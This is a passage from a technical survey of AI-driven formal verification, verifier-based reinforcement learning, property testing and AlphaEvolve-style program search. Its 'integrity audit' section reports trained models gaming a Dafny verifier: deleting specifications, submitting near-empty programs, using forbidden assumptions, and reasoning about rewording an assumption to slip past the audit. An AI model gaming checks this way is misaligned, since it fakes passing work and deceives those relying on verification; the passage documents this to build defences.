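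Lean can also show where a proof is still incomplete. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to other zeta functions. An independent check published the next day confirmed that the code compiles and relies on exactly three axioms beyond the standard ones, each meant to state a theorem from the literature. The extension can't be counted as proved until people confirm that those axioms match the published theorems.

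## Verified programming and rewards from program verifiers

A proof checker can also verify software if someone states what the program should do as a theorem about every possible input. The proposer then has to write both the program and the proof.

Some languages automate much of the proof. Dafny was designed for this, while Verus adds similar checks to Rust and Nagini adds them to Python.

### Binary search with a specification

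Binary search looks for a number x in a sorted array by comparing x with the middle element and discarding the half that can't contain it. In Dafny it could look like this:

```dafny
method BinarySearch(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  requires forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < a.Length ==> a[p] <= a[q]
  ensures i >= 0 ==> i < a.Length && a[i] == x
  ensures i < 0 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] != x
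{
  var lo, hi := 0, a.Length;
  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < lo ==> a[k] != x
    invariant forall k :: hi <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] != x
  {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] < x { lo := mid + 1; }
    else if a[mid] > x { hi := mid; }
    else { return mid; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The specification consists of one `requires` line and two `ensures` lines. The `requires` line is a precondition, which must be true when the program starts. Here, the array must be sorted. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must be true when the program ends. Here, x must be at position i if the result i is zero or more, and nowhere in the array if i is negative.

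The `invariant` lines are part of the proof. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. The last two invariants are that x is not in the parts of the array the search has discarded.

### Turning the program into formulas

The array can have any length, so Dafny can't check the loop one pass at a time. Instead it checks that the invariants hold at the start and that any single pass preserves them. This is the same induction that proved n² + n even in the Lean example. Dafny turns these checks into logical formulas called proof obligations:

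| Obligation | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| The invariants hold before the loop | The search has not discarded anything yet |
| Each pass preserves them | The array is sorted, so a discarded half can't contain x |
| `a[mid]` is inside the array | `mid` is at least `lo` and less than `hi` |
| The loop ends | `hi - lo` shrinks on every pass |
| The postconditions hold at each `return` | At `return -1`, `lo` equals `hi`, so the search has discarded the whole array |

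An automatic logic solver then looks for a counterexample to each formula. Suppose `a[mid]` is less than x, so the program sets `lo` to `mid + 1`. The second invariant would now fail if x were at some position k up to `mid`. But the array is sorted, so a[k] ≤ a[mid] < x, and a[k] can't equal x. The solver finds this contradiction, so the proposer doesn't have to write out the argument.

If the proposer writes `hi := mid - 1` by mistake, the search can skip an element. With the array [5, 8] and x = 5, the program checks 8, sets `hi` to 0 and returns −1, although 5 is in the array. Dafny reports that the loop may not maintain the last invariant, which points the proposer to the line that changes `hi`.

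A correct program can fail verification if its proof is incomplete. If the proposer leaves out the last invariant, the code still works, but Dafny cannot prove the second postcondition. Adding the missing invariant fixes the proof without changing the code. Such a verifier is sound but incomplete, like the TypeScript constraint described earlier.

Verus would also reject `lo + hi` because Rust's integers, unlike Dafny's, have a maximum value, and the sum of two large positions could exceed it. Writing `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` avoids the problem. Ordinary tests rarely find this bug because it appears only with enormous arrays.

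### Writing the program and proof in Lean

In Lean, the program is a definition and its correctness is a separate theorem. The proposer proves the theorem with tactics, so it has to supply many steps that Dafny's solver would find automatically. But Dafny's solver may time out on a proof obligation, and then the proposer can only guess which hints would help. In Lean, the proposer can break a hard step into smaller ones until each is provable.

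*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) includes a task, in both Lean and Verus, to write a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification defines how to convert a list to an ordinary number and requires the result's value to equal the sum of the inputs' values. It doesn't describe how to carry digits, so the model has to work out a method and prove that it works for lists of any length.

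### Benchmarks for code with proofs

DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore the invariants and other proof hints removed from 782 Dafny programs. When the benchmark was released, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68% of them. Bursuc and colleagues reported 96% in 2025. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 on 129 of the programs.

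Bursuc and colleagues built a much larger benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications for vericoding, their term for writing a program and its proof from such a specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks aren't identical across languages, so the gaps don't measure the effect of language alone. Adding a description in English made no significant difference.

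Verina has 189 tasks in Lean. In its original form, it also tests whether a model can write the specification.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) retested 423 of the Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark, including all of Verina, with the specifications supplied. The first test allowed five attempts without reasoning or tools. The second let the model reason, search Mathlib with a tool and see its earlier attempts in one continuous conversation. The last column shows the results of a tree search with the same limit of 50 model calls.

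| Model and tasks | Five attempts, no reasoning | Agent, 10 calls | Agent, 50 calls | Tree search, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, all 423 | 24.6% | 60.3% | 95.0% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4, Verina | 21.7% | 60.3% | 96.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4, arithmetic on very large numbers | 9.7% | 19.4% | 87.1% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, all 423 | 0.0% | 36.6% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

The GPT-5.4 agent had solved 20 of the 62 large-number tasks after 20 calls, and it solved 22 more in the next ten. A developer who stopped after 20 calls would have badly underestimated the model.

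Yao suspected that the agent was getting stuck on its first idea, and designed the tree search to prevent this. A parent agent gives several subagents different strategies, and each works for up to five turns and reports what blocked it. The parent can adopt one of their partial proofs as the new starting point or go back to an earlier one. But this search did much worse than the plain agent. The first subagent alone solved over 40% of the tasks, and much of the remaining structure therefore added little.

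A second version kept each subagent's whole conversation, so the parent could resume any that looked promising. It solved more of the moderately difficult tasks with fewer tokens, but the plain agent did better on the hardest tasks, where long uninterrupted work was most useful. The simplest agent in AlphaProof Nexus also did surprisingly well.

GPT-5.4 has solved nearly all of these 423 tasks, most of which are small and self-contained. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a harder test, Dalek Bench, in which a model must complete proofs inside an existing Lean project without changing the trusted specification. The model has to find and use the project's definitions and lemmas.

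### Using the verifier as a reward

Most systems use a program verifier only to check a trained model's output. Ma, Zhang and colleagues also used Dafny and Nagini to train models with reinforcement learning. Their largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters.

The models were given two kinds of task. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program and its specification and has to write the missing proof hints. In code generation, it receives only the specification and has to write the program as well. It has up to 20 turns, in which it can run the verifier, execute the code or submit an answer, and its best submission counts.

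Under the obvious reward of 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else, the model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail, even if one was a single step from success. This is because the training method compares several attempts at the same task, eight for the largest model, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, but failed attempts all score 0.

#### Credit for partial proofs

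Ma, Zhang and colleagues instead reward the share of proof obligations that an attempt satisfies. They sort obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety checks such as array bounds, loop invariants and termination. If a task has N obligations in a category and the verifier reports e failures, the score for that category is

r = max(0, N − e) / N.

The obligation ratio, Ω, is the weighted average of these scores over the categories the task uses. In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and the others 0.25. In annotation repair, invariants have a weight of 1, postconditions 0.5, and the others 0.25.

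The number of proof obligations is fixed before the model starts. Otherwise, the model could add trivial invariants such as `true` and get credit for proving them.

For annotation repair, the reward also uses hidden probes from a reference proof. Each probe is a statement, such as "x is not to the left of `lo`", that the environment inserts into the model's program to check whether the model's invariants imply it. The environment inserts the probe as a separate assertion because Dafny may assume one loop invariant while checking another, so a probe inserted as an invariant could be used to help prove itself. After the group removes probes that hold without added hints, most DafnyBench repair tasks have none left, so the probes mainly affect harder tasks.

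One logged episode shows how the score rises. The program counts how often a key appears in an array and returns true if it appears exactly once. The model first claimed that the counter never exceeds 1, which is false if the key appears twice. The verifier rejected this invariant and the postcondition. With one postcondition and two invariant obligations,

Ω = (0.5 × 0 + 1 × ½) / (0.5 + 1) = ⅓.

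The model then replaced the claim with a correct one that linked the counter to the returned value, which raised Ω to ⅔. On the third attempt Ω reached 1, but Dafny still couldn't prove an assertion the model had added, because the proof didn't state that the first i elements are the whole array when i equals the array's length. The fourth attempt stated this and passed. A pass-or-fail reward would have given the first three attempts the same failing score.

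#### The integrity audit

As in the work on quantum programs, a model could pass verification by weakening the specification. If it deleted both `ensures` lines from binary search, a program that always returned −1 would pass. The model could also use `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a statement without proof, like `sorry` in Lean.

Every submission therefore goes through an audit. One check compares the specification with the original, clause by clause, while ignoring differences in formatting. Another looks for assumptions, axioms and other ways to skip a proof. The final score is

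s = Ω − 1 if the specification changed − 3 if the proof check failed + 2 if the program verified honestly.

| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies the program honestly | 2 to 3 |
| Submits an honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies the program after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Never submits anything | −1.5 |
| Assumes something it had to prove | −2 or less |

In one episode, a model submitted an almost empty program, and Dafny verified it because there was nothing left to prove. The audit detected that the specification was missing, and the submission scored −0.6. On the next turn, the model restored the program, added the necessary invariant and passed.

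At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model. For the largest model, the failure rate fell to almost zero. But the proof check depends on a list of forbidden constructs, so it can miss unlisted ones. In another episode, a model used a forbidden assumption to complete an impossible task. After the penalty, its reasoning included a discussion of whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

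#### The frozen proof specialist

The models were better at writing programs than proofs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a specialist model to repair annotations, froze its weights and used it to help a second model generate code. When the second model submits a program, the specialist replaces the proof hints with its own. The environment scores both versions and keeps the higher score, so bad hints from the specialist can't lower the reward.

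The largest model verified 93.5% of the DafnyBench test tasks with the specialist and 88.7% without it. On SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on real bug reports, the figures were 100% and 87.5%. A small specialist helped less, because a model must be able to write proofs to repair another model's.

### What the training achieved

The table shows the largest model's results on tasks held out from training, with Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison.

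| Task | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code generation | 66.1% | 93.5% | 97.6% |
| SWE-Proof, code generation | 56.3% | 100% | 97.3% |
| DafnyBench, annotation repair | 67.4% | 76.7% | 95.4% |
| SWE-Proof, annotation repair | 3.1% | 68.8% | not given |

The pass-or-fail reward, with the same training budget and its own specialist, reached 71.0% on DafnyBench code generation. Partial credit added 22.5 points there but only 1.5 points in annotation repair, which is about two programs out of 129.

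Training the model to imitate the reference solutions gave 53.2% on code generation, which is worse than no training. Ma, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to repair failed proofs from finished ones. The training also used single answers, while the test allowed many turns, which may explain part of the drop.

The figures after training are probably somewhat too high. The group tested the model every five steps and reported its best result on the held-out tasks, so luck could influence which version it chose. There were only 124 code generation tasks from DafnyBench and 109 from SWE-Proof. The rival training methods had the same advantage, so this affects the comparison between rewards less.

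The model earned its perfect score on SWE-Proof by writing and proving small Python programs that represent the required behaviour, separate from the real projects, so the score doesn't mean that it fixed every bug. In a further experiment, the model also had to change the project's code, and its reward included the project's hidden tests. The share of bugs it fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5% with the specialist. Without the specialist, it rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no statistically significant trend.

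### Transfer to an unfamiliar verifier

Ma, Zhang and colleagues also tested the Dafny-trained model on Verus, which it had not used during this training. On code generation, its successes rose from 16 to 34 out of 93 (17.2% to 36.6%), which is unlikely to be due to chance. On annotation repair, they rose from 8 to 11 out of 84, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The model had difficulty using Verus. In code generation, 70.4% of its turns after training contained no action the environment could read, up from 51.0% before. It still solved more tasks than before because its readable answers were much better. Most of its successes came on the first submission.

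Some of what the model learned from Dafny is therefore useful elsewhere. But Dafny and Verus both use preconditions, postconditions, invariants and an automatic solver, so moving from one to the other is mostly a change of syntax. The experiment doesn't show that the skill would transfer to Lean, where the model would have to build the proof itself. The weak result on annotation repair also makes it unclear how much the model learned about proofs.

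### Finding bugs in existing code

A model trained to prove theorems can also help find bugs in software already in use. The Decoder article *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs* describes a free Lean model from the French company Mistral AI. The model's training focused on mathematics, and Mistral reports that it solved 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam university competition. The company also had it scan 57 open-source repositories, where it found five previously unknown bugs, including an overflow in the Rust library varinteger.

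These are Mistral's own figures, and a count of bugs found doesn't show how many the model missed or how many false alarms people had to check. Overflow is also unusually easy to check for, because a number that exceeds its maximum is almost always a mistake, whatever the program is for. The same is true of reading past the end of an array or dividing by zero.

### Someone has to write the specification

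Cade Metz of the *New York Times* reports that start-ups such as &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to verify the world's software with Lean. Whether something is a bug usually depends on what the program is supposed to do, so someone has to write that down as a formal specification before an AI system can prove anything about the program. Very little software has a formal specification, because formal verification has always taken far more human work than programming.

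It isn't easy to write a formal specification from an ordinary bug report. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote specifications for the 500 reported issues in Python projects that make up the benchmark used in the training experiment above. One issue was that the plotting library Matplotlib didn't scale an axis to fit a certain kind of histogram. The formal specification requires a box that contains every point of the plot and touches the outermost point on each side. The bug report doesn't mention a box, and without the second condition an enormous box would pass.

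The specifications are also long. The median specification in the Nagini version has 117 lines, while the fixes in this collection average 14 lines of code.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested how much a specification helps Claude Opus 4.8. Without one, the model resolved 85.0% of the issues. When it had to write its own specification and verify a program against it, it resolved between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verifier. With a correct specification, it resolved between 94.0% and 96.2%. Part of this gain came from learning which functions to change, but that information alone raised the rate only to 88.2%.

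In a separate test, the model wrote specifications without having to fix the code. Only 56% passed a review by other language models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was a specification that covered only part of the behaviour the issue called for, so a program could pass the verifier without fixing the bug.

An automated process produced the correct specifications in SWE-Proof, but it had access to the finished fix and the hidden tests. A developer with a new bug has neither, so the process can't yet supply specifications for unsolved problems.

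## Property tests and scoring programs in place of proofs

Even without a formal specification, programmers can usually name a few facts that must be true of any correct version of a program. For example, decompressing a compressed file must give back the original. A computer can check such facts on thousands of inputs in a few seconds. This eliminates most bad candidates and costs far less than a proof, though it doesn't prove the program correct.

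For many goals there is also no theorem to prove. Engineers who want a data centre to waste less memory need to measure how much each candidate wastes, and a search can then try to reduce that amount.

### A property test for a sorting function

This Python sorting function has a bug. It turns the list into a set before sorting it, which deletes duplicates:

```python
def my_sort(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))

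@given(lists(integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    out = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(out, out[1:]))
    assert Counter(out) == Counter(xs)
```

The `@given` line is the input generator, which produces random lists of integers. The two `assert` lines state the properties. The first requires each element to be no larger than the next, and the second requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. The function always satisfies the first property but fails the second if a number appears twice.

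Suppose the first failure is on the list [17, −4, 9, 17, 62]. The testing tool then looks for a simpler list that also fails, a process called shrinking:

| List tried | Does the test still fail? |
|---|---|
| [−4, 9, 17, 62] | No, so the tool puts the first 17 back |
| [17, 9, 17, 62] | Yes |
| [17, 17, 62] | Yes |
| [17, 17] | Yes |
| [17] | No |
| [0, 17] | No |
| [0, 0] | Yes |

The tool reports [0, 0], which makes the cause much easier to see.

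QuickCheck, a Haskell tool that Koen Claessen and John Hughes presented in 2000, popularized this method. Programmers who define a new kind of input for QuickCheck usually also write the code that shrinks it. Hypothesis, the main tool for Python, instead shrinks the sequence of random choices that produced the input, so the generator could have produced every simpler input that Hypothesis tries.

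The generator largely determines what a test can find. If it draws five numbers from 0 to 9, about 70% of the lists contain a duplicate. If it draws five from a range of two billion, only about one list in 200 million does, and the test will almost certainly miss the bug.

### How often a wrong program passes

If a program is wrong on a share q of the inputs that the generator produces, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For 3,000 tests:

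| Share of inputs on which the program is wrong | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | less than one in a trillion |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 74% |
| 0.0001% | 99.7% |

Out of 10,000 programs that are each wrong on 0.1% of inputs, about 500 would pass. With 9,200 tests, only about one would.

A search makes the problem worse because it selects programs by their test results. Suppose it has generated those 10,000 wrong programs and ten correct ones. If each wrong program has a 95% chance of failing, about 500 of them will pass along with the ten correct ones, so about 98% of the programs that pass will be wrong.

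Reusing the same tests is riskier still. A program that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs fails about three of 3,000 tests. If the system shows those failures to the proposer, the proposer may correct the underlying mistake or add a special case for each of the three inputs. A program with these special cases passes the same tests every time but is still wrong on 0.1% of other inputs.

Fresh inputs avoid this. Another 3,000 random tests on the 507 or so programs that passed would leave about 35, including all ten correct ones. If each test takes a millisecond, both rounds take less than nine hours on one processor, which costs under a dollar at typical cloud prices. Testing first is useful even to someone who wants a proof. If an attempt at a proof costs $1, trying to prove the remaining 35 programs correct costs $35, compared with about $10,000 for all the original programs.

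### Models that write properties to repair code

Property-based testing is less common than testing with fixed examples because good properties take thought to write. Language models were not much help at first. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could write correct tests for only 21% of the properties stated in library documentation. They also measured whether each test could detect violations by running it on versions of the code altered to break the property. A property such as "the output is a list" would pass on correct code but detect almost none of these planted bugs. *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) applies a similar check, called mutation testing, to properties that models write for blockchain programs.

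*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used properties to help models repair their own code. One model, the generator, writes a program, and another, the tester, writes five properties and 64 test inputs in each round. If the task is to split a number into prime factors, one property is that the factors multiply to the original number. If the program returns only [2] for the input 4, the tester reports that 2 is not equal to 4. The generator then revises the program, for up to five rounds.

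This works because a property is often easier to write than the program. On 100 competition problems, a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters solved 63 but wrote checks that separated right from wrong solutions for 87. On the 34 hardest problems, it solved 11 and wrote such checks for 26.

Model-written properties can also be wrong, so the system discards any that contradict the examples in the problem statement. He and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the method on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems:

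| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 64.4% |
| Report the shortest failing input, not a random one | 67.2% |
| Add model-written properties | 68.5% |
| Discard properties that contradict known examples | 71.6% |
| Allow several rounds of repair | 76.5% |

The properties added only 1.3 points before the system filtered out bad ones, and filtering added another 3.1. Using shorter counterexamples helped about as much as filtering and doesn't require properties.

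The properties also missed many errors. Before the tester added them, 25.3% of the programs ran normally but gave wrong answers. The properties exposed about half of these, but 12.6% of all programs still gave wrong answers without any warning.

Stronger models did not gain less in this experiment. On LiveCodeBench, the method raised the score of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the weakest of the six models, by 7.4 points and that of Claude Sonnet 4 by 12.4. On real software issues from SWE-bench, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 65.5% to 70.2%. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may benefit less.

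In one case study, the generator wrote a shortcut for simulating a long process. The tester checked the shortcut against a slow, step-by-step simulation on small inputs. The results differed, so the generator switched to a different algorithm, which was correct.

### Bugs in published libraries

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, used property tests to look for bugs in 100 popular Python packages. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 a prompt and a terminal. For each of 933 modules, the agent read the code and documentation, wrote Hypothesis tests and ran them. If a test failed, the agent had to decide whether the code or the test was wrong before reporting a bug.

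The prompt told the agent to test only properties that the code claims to have, and suggested common kinds:

- Encoding a value and decoding it returns the original.
- A fast version of a function agrees with a simple one.
- Doing an operation twice has the same effect as doing it once.
- Two results have a known relationship even if neither value is known, such as sin(π − x) = sin(x).

The agent produced 984 bug reports. Maaz and colleagues had the model score them all, then reviewed 50 chosen at random from the top-scoring 80%. They judged 56% of these valid bugs and 32% worth reporting to the developers. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a later scale, 18 were valid.

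The run cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report. Maaz and colleagues divide $5.56 by 56%, the share of sampled reports that were valid, to get $9.93 per valid bug. But their sample excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of the reports. If none of those were valid, the cost would be about $12.40 per valid bug. The two reviewers often disagreed at first about what counted as a bug.

One valid bug was in NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python. Because of rounding errors, a function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative numbers. Another bug was in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud, where a function that was supposed to split a dictionary into pieces returned the first piece over and over. The developers of both packages accepted fixes.

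Many false alarms came from properties that seemed reasonable but weren't what the developers intended. For example, the agent found that a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The developers replied that this was intentional and came from the difference between the Julian calendar and the modern one, though they agreed it was confusing.

### Testing a conjecture before proving it

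Random tests can also keep a theorem prover from working on false statements. In the earlier Lean example, writing `k + n` instead of `k + n + 1` led to the false goal (n + 1)² + (n + 1) = 2(k + n). With n = 0 and k = 0, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0, so a single test can disprove the goal. Lean's `plausible` tactic tests goals on random examples in this way.

The generator has to produce values that satisfy the proof's assumption that n² + n = 2k. If it draws n and k separately from 0 to 100, only about one pair in 730 satisfies this, and the rest are useless. Drawing n and calculating k from it is much better.

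A statement can pass many tests and still be false. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39 but gives 41² for n = 40. Some claims, such as Erdős problem 125, are about what happens as numbers grow without limit, and no single example can refute them.

Random examples test many inequalities poorly, because only very unusual objects come close to violating them. A search can score each object by how close it comes to a violation and look for objects with better scores. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes using AlphaEvolve to look for counterexamples to possible inequalities before trying to prove them.

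### FunSearch and the search for programs

Suppose the goal is a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loops of three or four links. There are about 10³⁶⁹ possible networks. A simple search starts with a random one, adds or removes a link, and keeps the change if the score improves. It often gets stuck on a network that no single change can improve.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, searches for a program that builds such an object. A language model writes variations of earlier programs, and a scoring program runs each one and scores the result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can help even though calling a language model takes far more computation than changing one link. The best objects are often highly regular, so a short program can describe them, while most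 of the messy objects where a simple search gets stuck have no short description.

FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a certain kind of grid without any three lying in a line. It also found better rules for packing items into bins. But it could change only one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needed millions of samples from a small model.

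### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve extends FunSearch to whole files of code in any language, and thousands of samples are usually enough. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. The user supplies a scoring program and a working first version, with markers around the code that may change. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from its database to improve, and several others as inspiration.
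2. It writes a prompt with these programs, their scores, and any instructions or research papers from the user.
3. A language model proposes specific replacements for parts of the code.
4. The scoring program runs the new version, and the system stores it with its scores.

The 2025 version used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of ideas and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones.

If the system always worked on the highest-scoring program, every candidate would soon look alike. The database therefore uses two ideas from earlier evolutionary methods. It keeps the best program of each of several kinds, even if that program scores below the overall best, and it lets separate populations develop side by side.

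Some programs take hours to evaluate, so AlphaEvolve can test them in stages. Suppose a quick test takes a second, a longer one takes a minute and the full test takes an hour, and only a tenth of the programs tested at each of the first two stages move on to the next. Testing 1,000 programs then takes about 12 hours instead of 1,000. The risk is discarding a program that does poorly on the quick test but would have done well on the full one.

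For most of their mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write search programs. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, so one call to a language model can produce a search through millions of objects. Early programs tend to make big changes, while later ones tend to make small refinements.

### Results in mathematics

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices the usual way takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they either worked only in special number systems or couldn't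 be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

The scoring program rounded the numbers in each candidate method to the nearest whole or half number so that it could check the method exactly. A method that passes is correct for all matrices, not just the ones tested.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Georgiev and colleagues tried it on 67 problems, with similar results. They found that AlphaEvolve works best when the score can rise in small steps and sometimes does poorly otherwise.

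The searches can be very cheap. On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues beat the published record for a few dollars, using a model that cost about a thirtieth as much per output token as a stronger one but needed about twice as many calls. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions.

A high score on a few examples doesn't prove a general pattern, but other tools can help prove it. For one problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that gave good constructions for many sizes. Google's Deep Think model then proved that the construction always works, and AlphaProof formalized the proof in Lean.

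*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper bound on this exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The exponent is the smallest w for which two large n×n matrices can be multiplied in roughly nʷ operations, and its exact value is a famous open question in computer science. About 60% of the improvement came from an optimization program the researchers had designed, and the rest from AlphaEvolve's changes to that program. Each evaluation took about five hours on a GPU. The search used ordinary decimals, which have rounding errors, so the researchers checked the final result with exact fractions.

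### Data centres and the training of Gemini

Google's data centres run jobs that need different amounts of processing power and memory. If a job uses up a machine's processors, the remaining memory is wasted because no other job can run there. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing a machine. If a job would use a share c of the machine's free processors and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

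−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job needs four processors and 16 GB of memory. Machine A has eight free processors and 32 GB, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has five free processors and 160 GB, so c is 0.8, m is 0.1 and the score is about −9. The rule picks A, which leaves four processors and 16 GB for another job. Putting the job on B would have left 144 GB of memory but only one free processor.

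AlphaEvolve tested its rules in a simulator on records of past workloads. Engineers then tested the best rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and deployed it across all of Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The rule only ranks machines that the existing software has approved, so it can't send a job to a machine that is unable to run it.

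AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. As with Halide's schedules, tile sizes affect speed but not the intended result. The search used half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers had collected, and the other half were used to test the rule. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so the kernel probably accounted for about a twentieth of the training time. Optimizing the kernel took days instead of months.

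By 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips. Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve reduced the extra data written by Spanner, Google's database, by 20%. The system became generally available to customers in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). Google sells AlphaEvolve and reported these results itself, and it hasn't published how many attempts failed.

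### Cheaper and simpler successors

Other groups have reproduced much of this with open software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a system built on OpenEvolve, another open version of AlphaEvolve, to find tables of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern.

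Some problems don't need the database of programs. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that keeps only the best program so far and prompts a model for one change at a time. For $28 in total, the script broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known ways to pack circles. A separate program checked each packing.

Other work has changed what the model writes or the feedback it receives. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) combines model-written programs with basin-hopping, an established method that repeatedly disturbs a good solution and then refines it. *Kernel-Smith* (2026), which searches for faster GPU kernels, gives the model error messages and detailed timings as well as a score.

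These low costs don't include the work of writing a good scoring program. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours, on average, to set up a mathematical problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. The setup time probably depends on how well people can define the goal in advance. The spheres in an arrangement are easy to count, but a useful scientific result may have to meet conditions that nobody thinks of until a program violates them.

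*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that detect certain kinds of content from a model's internal activity. Building a good environment for the search took a lot of work. Because the search selected probes by their scores, the probes improved less on separate test data than those scores had suggested.

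## Differentiable simulation and search by gradient

A scoring program gives each candidate one score, so a system like AlphaEvolve has to try a change to find out whether it helps. A differentiable simulator also returns the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each number in the design. The search adjusts all the numbers at once in the direction that improves the score fastest, then repeats.

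Suppose a robot's controller has 10,000 adjustable numbers, each with 100 possible settings. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible controllers, but a gradient search visits only those along a single path. Random changes are less effective because, in n dimensions, a random step typically has only 1/√n of its length along the gradient. With 10,000 numbers, a small random step changes the score by about 1% as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it makes the score worse.

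### One backward pass for every slope

Suppose a toy boat loses half its speed every second, and then its motor adds a push. If the boat starts from rest and gets three pushes of 4, its speed is 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 4 = 6, then 0.5 × 6 + 4 = 7. The target speed is 10, so the squared error is (7 − 10)² = 9.

To find out how each push affects the error, the computer works backwards. The slope of the error with respect to the final speed is 2 × (7 − 10) = −6. The third push adds directly to the final speed, so its slope is also −6. The second push loses half its effect before the end, which gives −3, and the first loses half again, which gives −1.5. Raising the third push by 0.1 should therefore cut the error by about 0.6. (It cuts it by 0.59.)

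This method is called reverse-mode differentiation. If a simulator computes each state from the previous state and an action, sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ), and the error L depends on the final state, then

∂L/∂sₜ = ∂L/∂sₜ₊₁ · ∂F/∂sₜ and ∂L/∂aₜ = ∂L/∂sₜ₊₁ · ∂F/∂aₜ.

Each line of the calculation reuses the result from the following time step, so one backward pass covers the whole trajectory. If a neural network, called a policy, chooses the actions, the pass continues into the network and gives a slope for every weight.

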